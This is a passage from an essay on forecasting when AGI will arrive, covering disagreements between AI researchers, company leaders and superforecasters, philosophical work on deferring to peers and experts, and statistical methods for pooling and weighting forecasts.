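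METR found a similar split in a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely AI was to advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. Most of their disagreement about acceleration was therefore about whether AI would pass such a test.

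The specialists and superforecasters still disagreed widely about AI's consequences. The pilot also asked about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling within a year. The specialists' median probability was over 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. The gap remained even when participants supposed that AI progress became three or ten times as fast, because many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such events. The medians could easily change in a larger survey, since the pilot had so few participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

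Forecasts of AI's effects have been tested much less than forecasts of its capabilities. Economic growth nearly always stays near its usual rate over a year or two, so correctly predicting that it would do so through 2026 is little evidence that a forecaster will be right about 2035. People who have been right about growth so far could still be wrong later if the new capabilities have large effects after a delay.

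### One surprise or several

The many missed forecasts may have only a few causes. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% to each of ten signs of rapid progress, another gives each of them 10%, and all ten happen. If the ten were independent, the results would raise the first forecaster's credibility relative to the second's by a factor of nearly ten million. If one breakthrough caused all ten, the factor would be only five.

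The early errors seem to share a cause, which is that most people underestimated how good language models would become. That mistake made their forecasts about essays, exams and code too slow. Planned Obsolescence notes that the researchers surveyed in 2016, whose forecasts were about right overall, expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language. Researchers surveyed in 2022, months before ChatGPT, did worse. They thought AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could do so by 2023 or 2024.

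A single surprise should also have been easy to learn from, and Steinhardt did learn from his. In mid-2022 he made new forecasts for the following summer, and the results landed at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both near the middle. But Alexander complains that top forecasters have kept missing in the same direction, although some experts he mentions don't think there is a problem to explain.

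The record looks most like two or three large surprises: language models in 2022, the faster trend since 2024 and, perhaps separately, research mathematics in 2026. That many surprises would make the first of the two imaginary forecasters 25 or 125 times as credible as the second. This is substantial evidence, but it comes entirely from a period when AI moved fast. A group that always says "sooner" will look good in that period whether or not its members understand AI. The same habit made AI's founders look foolish in the 1970s, and it hurt the tournament's experts on hydrogen and carbon capture.

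A fairer test needs some outcomes that were higher than people expected and some that were lower. The AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analysed comes closest to this, and its respondents with short timelines were no more accurate than the rest.

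## Whether to defer when others disagree

Someone who expects AGI around 2030 disagrees with most published AI researchers, and someone who expects it in 2060 disagrees with the company leaders. No group's record is good enough to settle who is right, so each of these people has to decide how much to adjust their own date in response to other people's. Philosophers have studied this question for decades, mostly through cases much simpler than AI.

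### The equal weight view

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. One works out that each person owes $43 and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks it is obvious that the friend who got $43 should become much less sure of it, and should now give the two answers roughly equal chances.

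Christensen points out that when someone as reliable as you reaches a different answer, the disagreement is as much evidence that you made a mistake as that she did. If two watches of the same make show 4:10 and 4:20, the one on your wrist is no more likely to be right. He also suggests considering who is more likely to be wrong before any disagreement arises. Suppose two equally good weather forecasters are about to study the same data. If asked which of them is more likely to be wrong if they disagree, both would say the chances are even. Each already knows that they will find their own reasoning convincing, so finding it convincing later gives them no new reason to favour it.

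Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this the equal weight view and gives a further argument for it. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and nobody tells you the results. Whenever you disagree, you think you are 70% likely to be right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times, and you would conclude you were the better judge without learning any of the results. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that you should have been only 50% confident each time.

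The argument depends on Elga's definition of a peer. Setting aside your reasoning on the disputed question, you count someone as a peer if you think they are as likely as you to be right when the two of you disagree. The same rule applies to advisers who are more or less reliable than you. If you would have given your friend an 80% chance of being right in such a disagreement, you should still give her 80% when one happens.

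Elga also separates trusting someone's judgement from trusting their information. Suppose a weather forecaster you trust puts the chance of rain at 5%, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, which is P′(rain | seeding) instead of P′(rain), where P′ stands for her probabilities.

This matters for AI because surveys go out of date quickly. In December 2026, even someone who completely trusts the expert panel's judgement should estimate what the panel would say if it knew what has happened since the spring, rather than adopt its 2050 date.

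### Deferring to a whole field

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) extends the argument to communities of experts. Gregory Lewis, who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, argues that your own conviction should count for no more than that of any one equally qualified person. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard each other's arguments. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%.
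2. Adam and Beatrice have no more reason than the outsider to favour either opinion, so they should say 60% too.
3. Adam can't move back towards 80% because he finds the leaf shapes convincing. They are already part of the reason he said 80%, so he would be counting them twice.
4. Averaging more peers helps further. If their errors are independent and centred on the truth, the average of 100 guesses has a typical error a tenth the size of one person's.
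5. People who know more or judge better deserve more weight. Someone who can see an atomic clock should ignore their sundial.
6. Most subjects have experts who have studied them for years. You should adopt their consensus, or be unsure if they are divided, whatever you think of the arguments yourself.

For AI timelines, the fourth step is the weakest, because most forecasts of AI capabilities have erred in the same direction, by underestimating progress. Lewis would let you correct for a bias you can identify, but here you would have to judge whether AI will keep progressing faster than people expect, which is a large part of what the groups disagree about.

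Lewis also considers people who, like company insiders, think they have evidence that the experts lack. He advises them to predict what the experts would conclude if they saw it, and says the natural test is to show them. Anthropic came close to doing this in autumn 2026, when it gave METR access to internal data and METR's staff came to agree that AI research was accelerating. The insiders' private evidence about the current pace of research therefore passed Lewis's test. Nobody has tested their AGI dates this way. Most other experts still can't judge the evidence because Anthropic redacted so much of it.

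Applying the rule to itself creates a well-known puzzle. Lewis admits that only a minority of epistemologists hold views like his, so a modest person should apparently stop being modest. He makes an exception for the question of how modest to be, and Elga (2010) defends a similar one in *How to disagree about how to disagree*. The exception looks a little convenient, but the puzzle doesn't show that people who ignore their peers make better forecasts.

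### What the evidence still counts for

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence people were disagreeing about. Suppose you give a hypothesis a 20% chance, a peer gives it 80%, and your shared evidence supports 20%. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who read the evidence correctly should have to move as far as the person who misread it.

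He thinks cases of near-agreement are worse for the equal weight view. Suppose the evidence supports only 30%, but one person says 70% and the other 90%. They meet and average their answers to get 80%. Neither had good reason to go above 30%, yet the equal weight view makes 80% the reasonable answer for both.

Kelly doesn't think you should ignore your peers either. He describes a mathematician who has found a valid proof. Her colleagues all examine it independently and reject it. She should become less confident, because even people who reason well can't be certain that they have done so. On Kelly's "total evidence view", a belief should reflect both the original evidence and what other people concluded from it. Which counts for more depends on the case, and the shared judgment of enough independent peers can outweigh almost any argument.

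A supporter of equal weight can reply that the person who misread the evidence feels just as sure, so both sides will think they are following the advice to "trust the evidence". That is a fair reply when two people disagree about what the same evidence means. Kelly's view is more useful for judging when deference matters most. When METR's tests in May 2026 showed a model already close to the panel's forecast for the end of the year, anyone who had seen the result had strong direct evidence and little reason to move towards the panel. The evidence about AGI in the 2040s is much weaker, so other people's opinions should count for more there.

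Critics also worry that equal weight would force people to suspend judgement on everything controversial. Elga thinks it wouldn't, because people rarely count their opponents as peers. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether people have souls and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion.

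Something similar may have happened in the 2022 tournament. A forecaster who thinks that larger models will keep improving, and that benchmarks measure real ability, will not regard someone who denies both as a peer on AGI. The other person will judge them the same way, so neither has to revise their forecast. Giving peers equal weight then has little effect in the disputes where people most need advice.

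But many questions about AGI eventually get answered, unlike those about abortion. In 2022 people disagreed about how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and now they know. A forecaster who was wrong about several such questions has reason, by their own standards, to treat former opponents more like peers.

### When experts have poor incentives

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues that outsiders can sometimes tell when a field is likely to be wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that you shouldn't expect to outguess the price of a heavily traded share, because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. But in many institutions nobody gains by correcting a mistake, so it can persist even if many people have noticed it.

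His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was keeping monetary policy too tight. Its officials would not personally profit from a better policy, so he saw no reason to assume that they had found it. He sided with economists who criticised the bank, and he thinks the improvement in Japan's economy after the bank loosened its policy supported their view. He also describes treating his wife's winter depression with far more light than usual after standard light therapy had failed.

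Lewis replied in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He divides Yudkowsky's position into two claims: that experts' incentives are often bad enough for a careful outsider to do better, and that the outsider can reliably tell when this is so. Unless both are true, he thinks, people should defer. He calls Yudkowsky's examples weak, because the argument about Japan came from a recognised authority and the medical case involved one patient. (On LessWrong, where Lewis posted the essay as Thrasymachus, a commenter warned readers not to assume that Yudkowsky was attacking only this strong form of modesty.)

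Lewis asks anyone who wants to dismiss the experts, "How are you better?" Even if the experts have a poor record, that favors your view over theirs only if your record is better. A bias that affects them may affect you too. If it doesn't, their greater knowledge may still outweigh the bias, and even if it doesn't, some other group may deserve your deference. Lewis finds that people known for being right against the consensus are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not.

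Yudkowsky's first claim is plausible for AGI dates. Researchers' careers don't depend on the accuracy of a forecast for 2047, and AI Impacts pays respondents for taking part, not for being right. The 2022 tournament did reward long-range forecasts, but for matching what other participants would say. This gives you little reason to trust yourself instead, because an amateur with a theory about AGI isn't scored on a 2047 forecast either. Poor incentives are mainly a reason for everyone to be less certain.

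Lewis also doubts contrarians less on this subject than on most. He credits the rationalist community, the writers and readers around Yudkowsky and LessWrong, with "one big win (re. AI)". He wrote this five years before ChatGPT, so he presumably meant that they had taken AI seriously early, not that they had the dates right.

A contrarian can be worth listening to without being right most of the time. Suppose that when a group predicts events that experts consider 2% likely, 30% of those events happen. The group would usually be wrong, but 2% would still be far too low an estimate. Lewis accepts that a good contrarian's disagreement should lower your confidence in the consensus. A government would probably change more plans if its estimated chance of AGI by 2030 rose from 2% to 30% than if it rose from 30% to 60%.

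Deference is also slow, as Lewis acknowledges, because you have to wait for experts to absorb new evidence. With AI, this delay can leave you with an outdated forecast. Anyone still deferring to the 2022 survey of researchers in late 2023 was using a date that the field no longer held.

### Which experts?

Lewis admits it can be hard to tell who the experts are. Suppose someone in the early 1940s had asked whether explosives would soon become many orders of magnitude more powerful. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To know whom to believe, you would have had to realise that the question was really about physics.

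Choosing which group to defer to on the date of AGI requires some theory of what drives AI progress, which means taking an inside view in Kahneman's sense. If progress depends mainly on computing power and money, company insiders know most about what is coming. If it depends on an idea nobody has had yet, researchers may be better judges of how far away that is. If bold predictions about technology usually fail for reasons nobody foresaw, superforecasters' caution is valuable. Someone who says they simply defer to the experts has already chosen a group, perhaps without noticing.

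Lewis suggests looking at which way opinion moves when the groups talk, or at what a third party concludes after hearing both. In his example, the American and German governments sided with the physicists. For AI, researchers and superforecasters have moved their forecasts towards the insiders' since 2022, and METR came to agree with insiders that AI was speeding up research. The shift in forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone was reacting to the same new models and the insiders may not have persuaded anybody. METR's conclusion is better evidence, but it concerns the present pace of research, not the date of AGI.

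He also suggests using your own judgement to break a question into parts, then deferring on each part. His example is the astronomers who thought space travel was infeasible, who agreed with the first rocket scientists about how much acceleration a spacecraft would need but knew little about whether anyone could produce it. Similarly, you might ask company staff what next year's models will do, roboticists when machines will be able to do physical work, and economists how quickly businesses will adopt the technology. This seems more sensible than deferring to one group on everything, although you still have to decide how the parts fit together.

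### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, but they may notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warns that fluent answers can come from practice instead of knowledge. This is a reason to be less impressed by fluent company leaders, who give many interviews but seldom have to defend a date in detail. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament wrote down their reasons, so readers can check them against events. One common reason, that recent progress was hype, now looks weak. The surveys of researchers mainly collect numbers, so novices have little argument to judge.

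**Agreement.** A second expert's support counts only if it is at least partly independent of the first's. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the strength of the evidence by this ratio:

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

If Y follows X 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. By the same reasoning, a guru and a thousand devoted followers count as one opinion.

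The thousands of researchers who answer surveys individually are probably the most independent of the three groups, though they read many of the same papers. The tournament's superforecasters debated in teams. Company leaders mostly made the same early bet on scaling, and Amodei used to work at Altman's company, so agreement among four leaders is much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters.

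Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the field's methods. A conference paper shows that other researchers think someone can do AI research. A superforecaster's title shows skill at short-range forecasting, mostly about world events. Running an AI company shows that someone can attract money and talented staff. None of these shows skill at forecasting AGI. In the study of infectious disease questions, experts who were also experienced forecasters did best, which suggests looking for people with credentials in both AI and forecasting.

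**Interests.** Goldman cites research which found that 38% of non-profit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Interests count most heavily against company leaders, although Anthropic's risk report shows that a company can also have reasons to understate progress. Superforecasters have less money at stake. Goldman also warns that a whole field can share biases, which novices will find hard to detect. Researchers' belief that AI would automate work like their own last may have been one such bias.

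Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can judge in advance often become easy to check later. Hardly anyone could have said in 2000 whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, people who can't follow the mathematics can now find out that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. On recent AI capabilities, company leaders have a better track record than researchers and superforecasters, though the leaders' predicted dates have tended to be early.

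The leaders therefore do best on the test Goldman values most and worst on interests. Their record helps to show how much their interests matter for short-range forecasts, many of which missed by a year or less. It can't show how much money and selection distort their AGI dates, so a novice has to guess, without the knowledge of AI that would improve the guess.

### Reference class tennis

The same difficulty arises when the reference class consists of past events. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for.

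Hanson compared advanced AI with past accelerations in economic growth. On his rough estimates, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, every 1,000 years in the farming era, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became about 250 times faster in the first transition and 67 times faster in the second. If AI caused another jump of that size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson also expected the gains to spread through much of the economy, as they had before, instead of going to one small team.

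Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong reference class. He argued that farmers and factory owners had much the same brains as hunters, whereas AI would change the intelligence doing the inventing and might then improve itself further. He thought the evolution of human intelligence was a better comparison, because it let one species overtake all the others. On that basis, a single AI project might pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson replied that forecasters should prefer concepts that had already helped explain other data, such as those economists use to study growth.

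People call this kind of argument reference class tennis. One side offers a class, the other responds with a different one, and each can point to a similarity that the other's class leaves out. To settle which similarities matter, they need a theory of how AI will develop, but they were using reference classes to avoid needing one. They could look at how well different classes worked in past disputes, but they would have to agree on which disputes were comparable.

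The same thing happens with classes of forecasters. Sceptics compare today's company leaders with AI's over-optimistic founders, while believers compare today's sceptics with the people who underestimated language models. Both comparisons are accurate, but neither gives a date for AGI.

A dispute over reference classes can end if the two classes imply different things about the near future. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's classes had only loose near-term implications, and the results so far are mixed. Several companies have stayed fairly close together, which is closer to Hanson's picture. But AI has begun to speed up AI research before visibly speeding up the economy, which better fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on self-improvement.

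### Impressions and beliefs

Even if deference makes individuals more accurate, it can make a community less so. Suppose Adam, Beatrice and Charlie study the tree separately and arrive at 80%, 40% and 40%. The average is 53%. But if Beatrice hears Adam's answer first, averages it with her own and announces 60%, anyone who averages the three public figures gets 60%, because they have counted Adam's opinion one and a half times.

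Lewis's remedy is to keep track of both the probability you reach from your own reading of the evidence and the one you believe after taking other people's views into account. Readers of the essay pointed out that some people already called these "impressions" and "beliefs", and traced the distinction to comments on a 2008 blog post by Hal Finney. Lewis thinks the impression is usually more helpful to publish, because others can combine it with their own. One reader preferred people to state both.

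Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories as a "worker ant" helping the profession towards the truth, but says a dictator should follow the consensus on policy. On timelines, someone might think the evidence points to AGI in 2030, but settle on 2040 after considering everyone else's forecasts. They could then plan around 2040 while still arguing for 2030.

Another commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one at a time. Each person's guess combines the crowd's average so far with their own observation:

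guess = D × (crowd average) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

If nobody defers, making the crowd 100 times larger cuts the typical error of its average to a tenth. If D, the degree of deference, is 80%, the formula implies that in the long run the same increase cuts the error only to about 40% of what it was. The commenter also found that when deference in the crowd is below about 78%, each individual does better by copying the average, so everyone has a selfish reason to stop contributing the observations it depends on.

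Several of the main timeline forecasts probably mix impressions and beliefs. Metaculus users can usually see the crowd's forecast before making their own. The 2022 tournament's long-range questions and the expert panel's AGI question each rewarded or required predictions of what other participants would say. Readers can't tell from the published medians how much each respondent had already deferred to the others. Surveys could reduce the problem by asking respondents for both their impression and their belief.

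If everyone only deferred, nobody would find out when the consensus was wrong. In his 2021 story, Kokotajlo published his own detailed predictions instead of repeating the researchers' dates, and other forecasters could learn from his successes and mistakes.

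## Combining the groups into one forecast

Anyone who gives weight to several groups has to combine their forecasts into one number. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research on how to do this and finds that a plain average is hard to beat.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2028, 2035 and 2048, and it arrives in 2032. They are wrong by 4, 3 and 16 years, so their squared errors are 16, 9 and 256, or 93.7 on average. The average of the three dates is 2037, which is five years late and has a squared error of only 25. The difference, 68.7, is the spread of the forecasts, measured as their average squared distance from 2037. The same rule holds for any set of forecasts:

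squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

Each forecaster's error is the error of the average forecast plus that forecaster's difference from the average. If we square these errors and average them over the group, the cross term vanishes because the differences above and below the average cancel out. The group's mean squared error therefore equals the squared error of the average forecast plus the mean squared difference from it. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit this rule to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby.

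By this measure, the average always does at least as well as the typical member of the group, but it can still be less accurate than the best member. The forecaster who said 2035 was off by only three years, but nobody could have known beforehand to choose that forecast.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points out that more spread doesn't make a group better by itself, because it usually comes with larger errors. If a fourth forecaster says 2150, the spread rises from 69 to 2,446, but the average moves to 2065, which is 33 years late.

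Averaging helps most when the forecasts fall on both sides of the truth, which *Forecasting* (2020) calls "bracketing". If AGI had arrived in 2027, all three original forecasters would have been too late, by ten years on average, and averaging their forecasts would not have reduced that error. Most forecasts of AI capabilities have been too late. Company leaders are the main exception, since they have tended to predict events too early. Adding their forecasts to those of researchers and superforecasters should therefore cancel some of the error, even for someone who trusts the leaders least.

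### Errors that forecasters share

Lewis's argument for modesty relied on the fact that 100 independent guesses have an average with a tenth of one person's typical error. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, gives the formula for errors that are correlated. If each of *n* forecasters has an error variance of σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

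(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As *n* grows, this falls towards ρσ² but not below it. The table applies the formula to forecasters who are each typically wrong by ten years.

| Number of forecasters | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 4 | 5 years | 7.9 years | 9.2 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 7.1 years | 9.0 years |
| No limit | 0 years | 7.1 years | 8.9 years |

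If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of forecasts is no more accurate than averaging two independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for AGI dates, but thousands of researchers who read the same papers may be equivalent to far fewer independent forecasters.

Aitchison and colleagues tested the value of independence with five AI forecasting models and 113 Metaculus questions. With five forecasts per question, the best combination was two from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, because the other models made such similar forecasts.

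The researchers chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, and they gave no confidence intervals, so the exact gains are uncertain. The result still suggests that someone who already has the expert panel's median will gain little from adding the panel's superforecasters, who mostly gave answers similar to the experts'. Adding a group that makes different mistakes would help more.

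### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Average dates become meaningless if some forecasters think AGI may never arrive, so it is usually better to combine probabilities for a fixed deadline. Suppose insiders give a 70% chance of AGI by 2030, AI experts 20% and superforecasters 5%. (These figures are invented. In 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than its experts did.)

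The plain average, which statisticians call linear pooling, is 32%. Logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds instead. The three log-odds are 0.85, −1.39 and −2.94, and their average of −1.16 converts back to 24%.

Averaging log-odds gives much more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100% than a plain average does. If the superforecasters said 0.1% instead of 5%, the plain average would fall only from 32% to 30%, but the log-odds average would fall from 24% to 8%. A single forecast of 0% would make the log-odds average 0% whatever the other groups said.

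Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, argue that the right formula for combining forecasts depends on how the forecasts relate to one another. For example, suppose someone asks whether a claim is true of Cambridge, without saying whether they mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, and the claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, the answer is the plain average, 55%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar case, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and a listener has no idea which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 3%.

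If two forecasters start from the same prior probability and then see independent evidence, averaging is too timid. With a prior of 50%, two such forecasts of 80% justify 94%, which comes from multiplying their odds. With any other prior, the calculation must also remove the extra copies of the prior, because each forecast already includes it. For three forecasts with odds *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃ and a shared prior π, the rule becomes

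combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × [(1 − π)/π]²

Multiplying the three groups' odds of AGI and correcting for a shared prior gives 3% if that prior was 50%, but 71% if it was 10%. The groups never agreed on a prior, and their evidence overlaps heavily, so combining their forecasts this way would be a mistake.

Log-odds averaging lies between these cases. Tammet and colleagues show that it is exactly right when two forecasters have independent evidence and both report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) reports that it has also performed very well on real forecasting data.

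*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) notes that plain averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. Some forecasters, including the Good Judgment Project, correct for this by "extremizing", or pushing the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. Extremizing would have made forecasts about AI less accurate. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning olympiad gold by July 2025, and doubling their log-odds would have cut that to 0.9%.

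The plain average seems the better default for AGI dates, because the groups disagree largely about which account of AI progress is correct. If one account is correct, the forecasts based on the others don't apply. This is closer to the Cambridge example than to a case where each group has independent evidence about the same question.

### How much the weights matter

The choice of formula usually matters less than the choice of weights. The table gives the three groups different shares of the total.

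| Weights for insiders, experts and superforecasters | Plain average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 49% | 45% |
| Equal | 32% | 24% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 16% | 11% |

Someone who mostly trusts insiders gets a plain average three times as high as someone who mostly trusts superforecasters. Switching formulas lowers the answer by less than a third in every row. Averaging therefore still requires choosing a reference class, because setting the weights means deciding how much to believe each group.

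### Updating weights from a track record

Track records offer a way to set the weights. Treat each group as a rival forecaster, and let its weight be the probability that it is the one to follow. By Bayes' rule, each resolved question changes the weights as follows:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the group gave to what happened

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' probabilities for what happened on the four AI questions were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the four questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who started with equal weights should now give the experts about 98% of the weight.

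But if all four outcomes reflect the same surprise about language models, they should count only once. The ratio is then between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, depending on which question best represents the surprise, which gives the experts a weight of 68–79%. This seems much closer to the truth, because the four outcomes probably did share that cause.

Even this range depends on counting only AI questions. Including the questions on hydrogen and carbon capture, where the experts were further off than the superforecasters, would reduce the experts' lead.

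Group averages are also only a rough stand-in for individual forecasts. Suppose half of a group gives each of two independent events a 40% chance, the other half gives each 2%, and both events happen. The group's average forecast is 21% for each event, which implies 4.4% for both. But calculating each person's probability for both events and then averaging gives 8%, so the group deserves almost twice as much credit. Nearly all of that credit should go to the first half, whose members gave the pair of events 400 times the probability that the others did. Reweighting individuals would be better, but the published medians don't allow it.

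Reweighting also can't correct a mistake that every group makes. In 2022 the AI experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 1%. Equal weights give 5%, and no set of weights can take the average above 9%. Someone who thinks both probabilities were too low has to adjust the forecasts directly, for example by estimating what each group would say after seeing the results from 2025 and 2026.

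### Does weighting by accuracy work?

Good forecasters tend to stay good. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses data from the US intelligence tournament and finds an average correlation of 0.70 between forecasters' accuracy in one season and the next. Answering more questions also raises a forecaster's score on this measure, so part of the correlation may come from people who were active in both seasons. Keeping only the forecasters with the best records made the crowd's combined forecast more accurate. The gains were harder to detect when the researchers used the median to combine forecasts, because the median was already more accurate than the mean and less affected by bad outliers.

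Elsewhere, weights calculated from past performance have often done worse than equal weights, which researchers call the "forecast combination puzzle". Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain that forecasters have to estimate the best weights from a limited record, and errors in those estimates make the combined forecast more variable.

In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) combined forecasts from the top 15 teams in a contest to predict Walmart's sales. Compared with equal weights, three methods of weighting by past performance reduced errors by about 1–2%, while relying on whichever team had the best record increased errors by 13%.

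Su and colleagues then tested weighting methods on a long-running survey in which professional forecasters predict US economic growth, unemployment and inflation. Weighting forecasters by past performance did worse than weighting them equally in most comparisons, perhaps because forecasters join and leave the survey. Their own method uses past accuracy but also gives less weight to forecasts far from the current consensus. It did best overall, reducing errors by 2.5–5.7%.

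Forecasting AI timelines is more like the economic survey than the sales contest, because the groups' membership changes, few members have answered the same questions, and the resolved questions differ greatly from the one about AGI. These are reasons to move only part of the way from equal weights. Penalising distance from the consensus seems riskier here, because it would have reduced the influence of the few people who expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2026.

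### Double counting

Averaging forecasts that look separate may count the same opinion several times, because forecasters read each other's forecasts. Fernandes illustrates this with three experts, whose numbers are multiplied by ten here to resemble timelines. They initially expect AGI in 10, 30 and 50 years, an average of 30. If the first two each average their own forecast with the third expert's, and the third averages all three, they report 30, 40 and 30 years, and the average rises to 33. The third expert's original forecast has 44% of the weight in that new average, and the other two have 28% each.

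If the other two had read the 10-year forecaster instead, the average would have fallen to 27. Fernandes finds that distortion is worst in networks where everyone listens to one central person. It is much smaller when all the experts consult the same number of others.

In November 2026, some forecasters shortened their timelines after reading METR's report on Anthropic. Pooling their new dates as if they were independent would count METR's evidence several times, and including an AI forecasting system that searches the web would count it once more. A simple remedy is to first combine the forecasts that rely on the same source, then give the result a single weight.

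The plain average has no way to separate what everyone knows from what only a few people know. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) offers a correction for one-off forecasts where nobody has a track record. Each person gives an estimate and also predicts the average of other people's estimates. The formula is

combined forecast = 3 × (average estimate) − 2 × (average prediction of others' estimates)

If people forecast 2040 on average but expect others to forecast 2043, the combined forecast is 2034. This assumes that people with private information expect others' forecasts to be closer to common knowledge, so the gap shows which way the private information points.

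This formula would be hard to use on the existing AGI surveys. The expert panel asked its members when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, but the formula also requires each member's own date for AGI. AI researchers also seem to misjudge how much they disagree with one another, and the formula doubles the effect of this mistake.

### Different definitions of AGI

Pooling makes sense only if the forecasts are about the same event. Grace's survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus define the milestone differently, so the average of their forecasts isn't the probability of any of the three events.

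One solution is to convert the forecasts to a single definition before combining them. Suppose the insiders' 70% is for AI that matches Nobel Prize winners by 2030, while the other two forecasts use the institute's definition. A forecaster might estimate that, if Nobel-level AI arrives by 2030, there is a 50% chance that AI will also do every mainly non-physical job cheaply by then. If AI can't do all those jobs without first reaching Nobel level, the converted forecast is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, and the equal-weight average falls from 32% to 20%. The 50% is a guess, but averaging the original figures is equivalent to using 100%.

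Conditional forecasts, such as the expert panel's median of 2050, also need converting to overall probabilities before they join the pool.

### Adding one's own forecast

A person can include their own model of AI progress in the average as one more forecast. If the model gives a 50% chance by 2030 and gets the same weight as each of the original three groups, the average rises from 32% to 36%. Equal weight is generous to one person's model, since each of the other forecasts represents a whole group. The philosophical case for treating peers equally doesn't justify giving the model more weight just because its author finds it convincing.

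The combined forecast should use the figure the person reached before looking at anyone else's, which Lewis's readers called an impression. Combining the experts' forecasts with a figure already adjusted towards them would count the experts twice.

The model may also rely on the same evidence as one of the groups. If it mainly extrapolates from METR's data and the companies' own results, it should probably share the insiders' weight. Giving the model and the insiders one-sixth each, and the other two groups one-third each, lowers the average from 36% to 28%. This is lower than the average without the model, because the model's 50% takes half the weight that the insiders' 70% would otherwise have.
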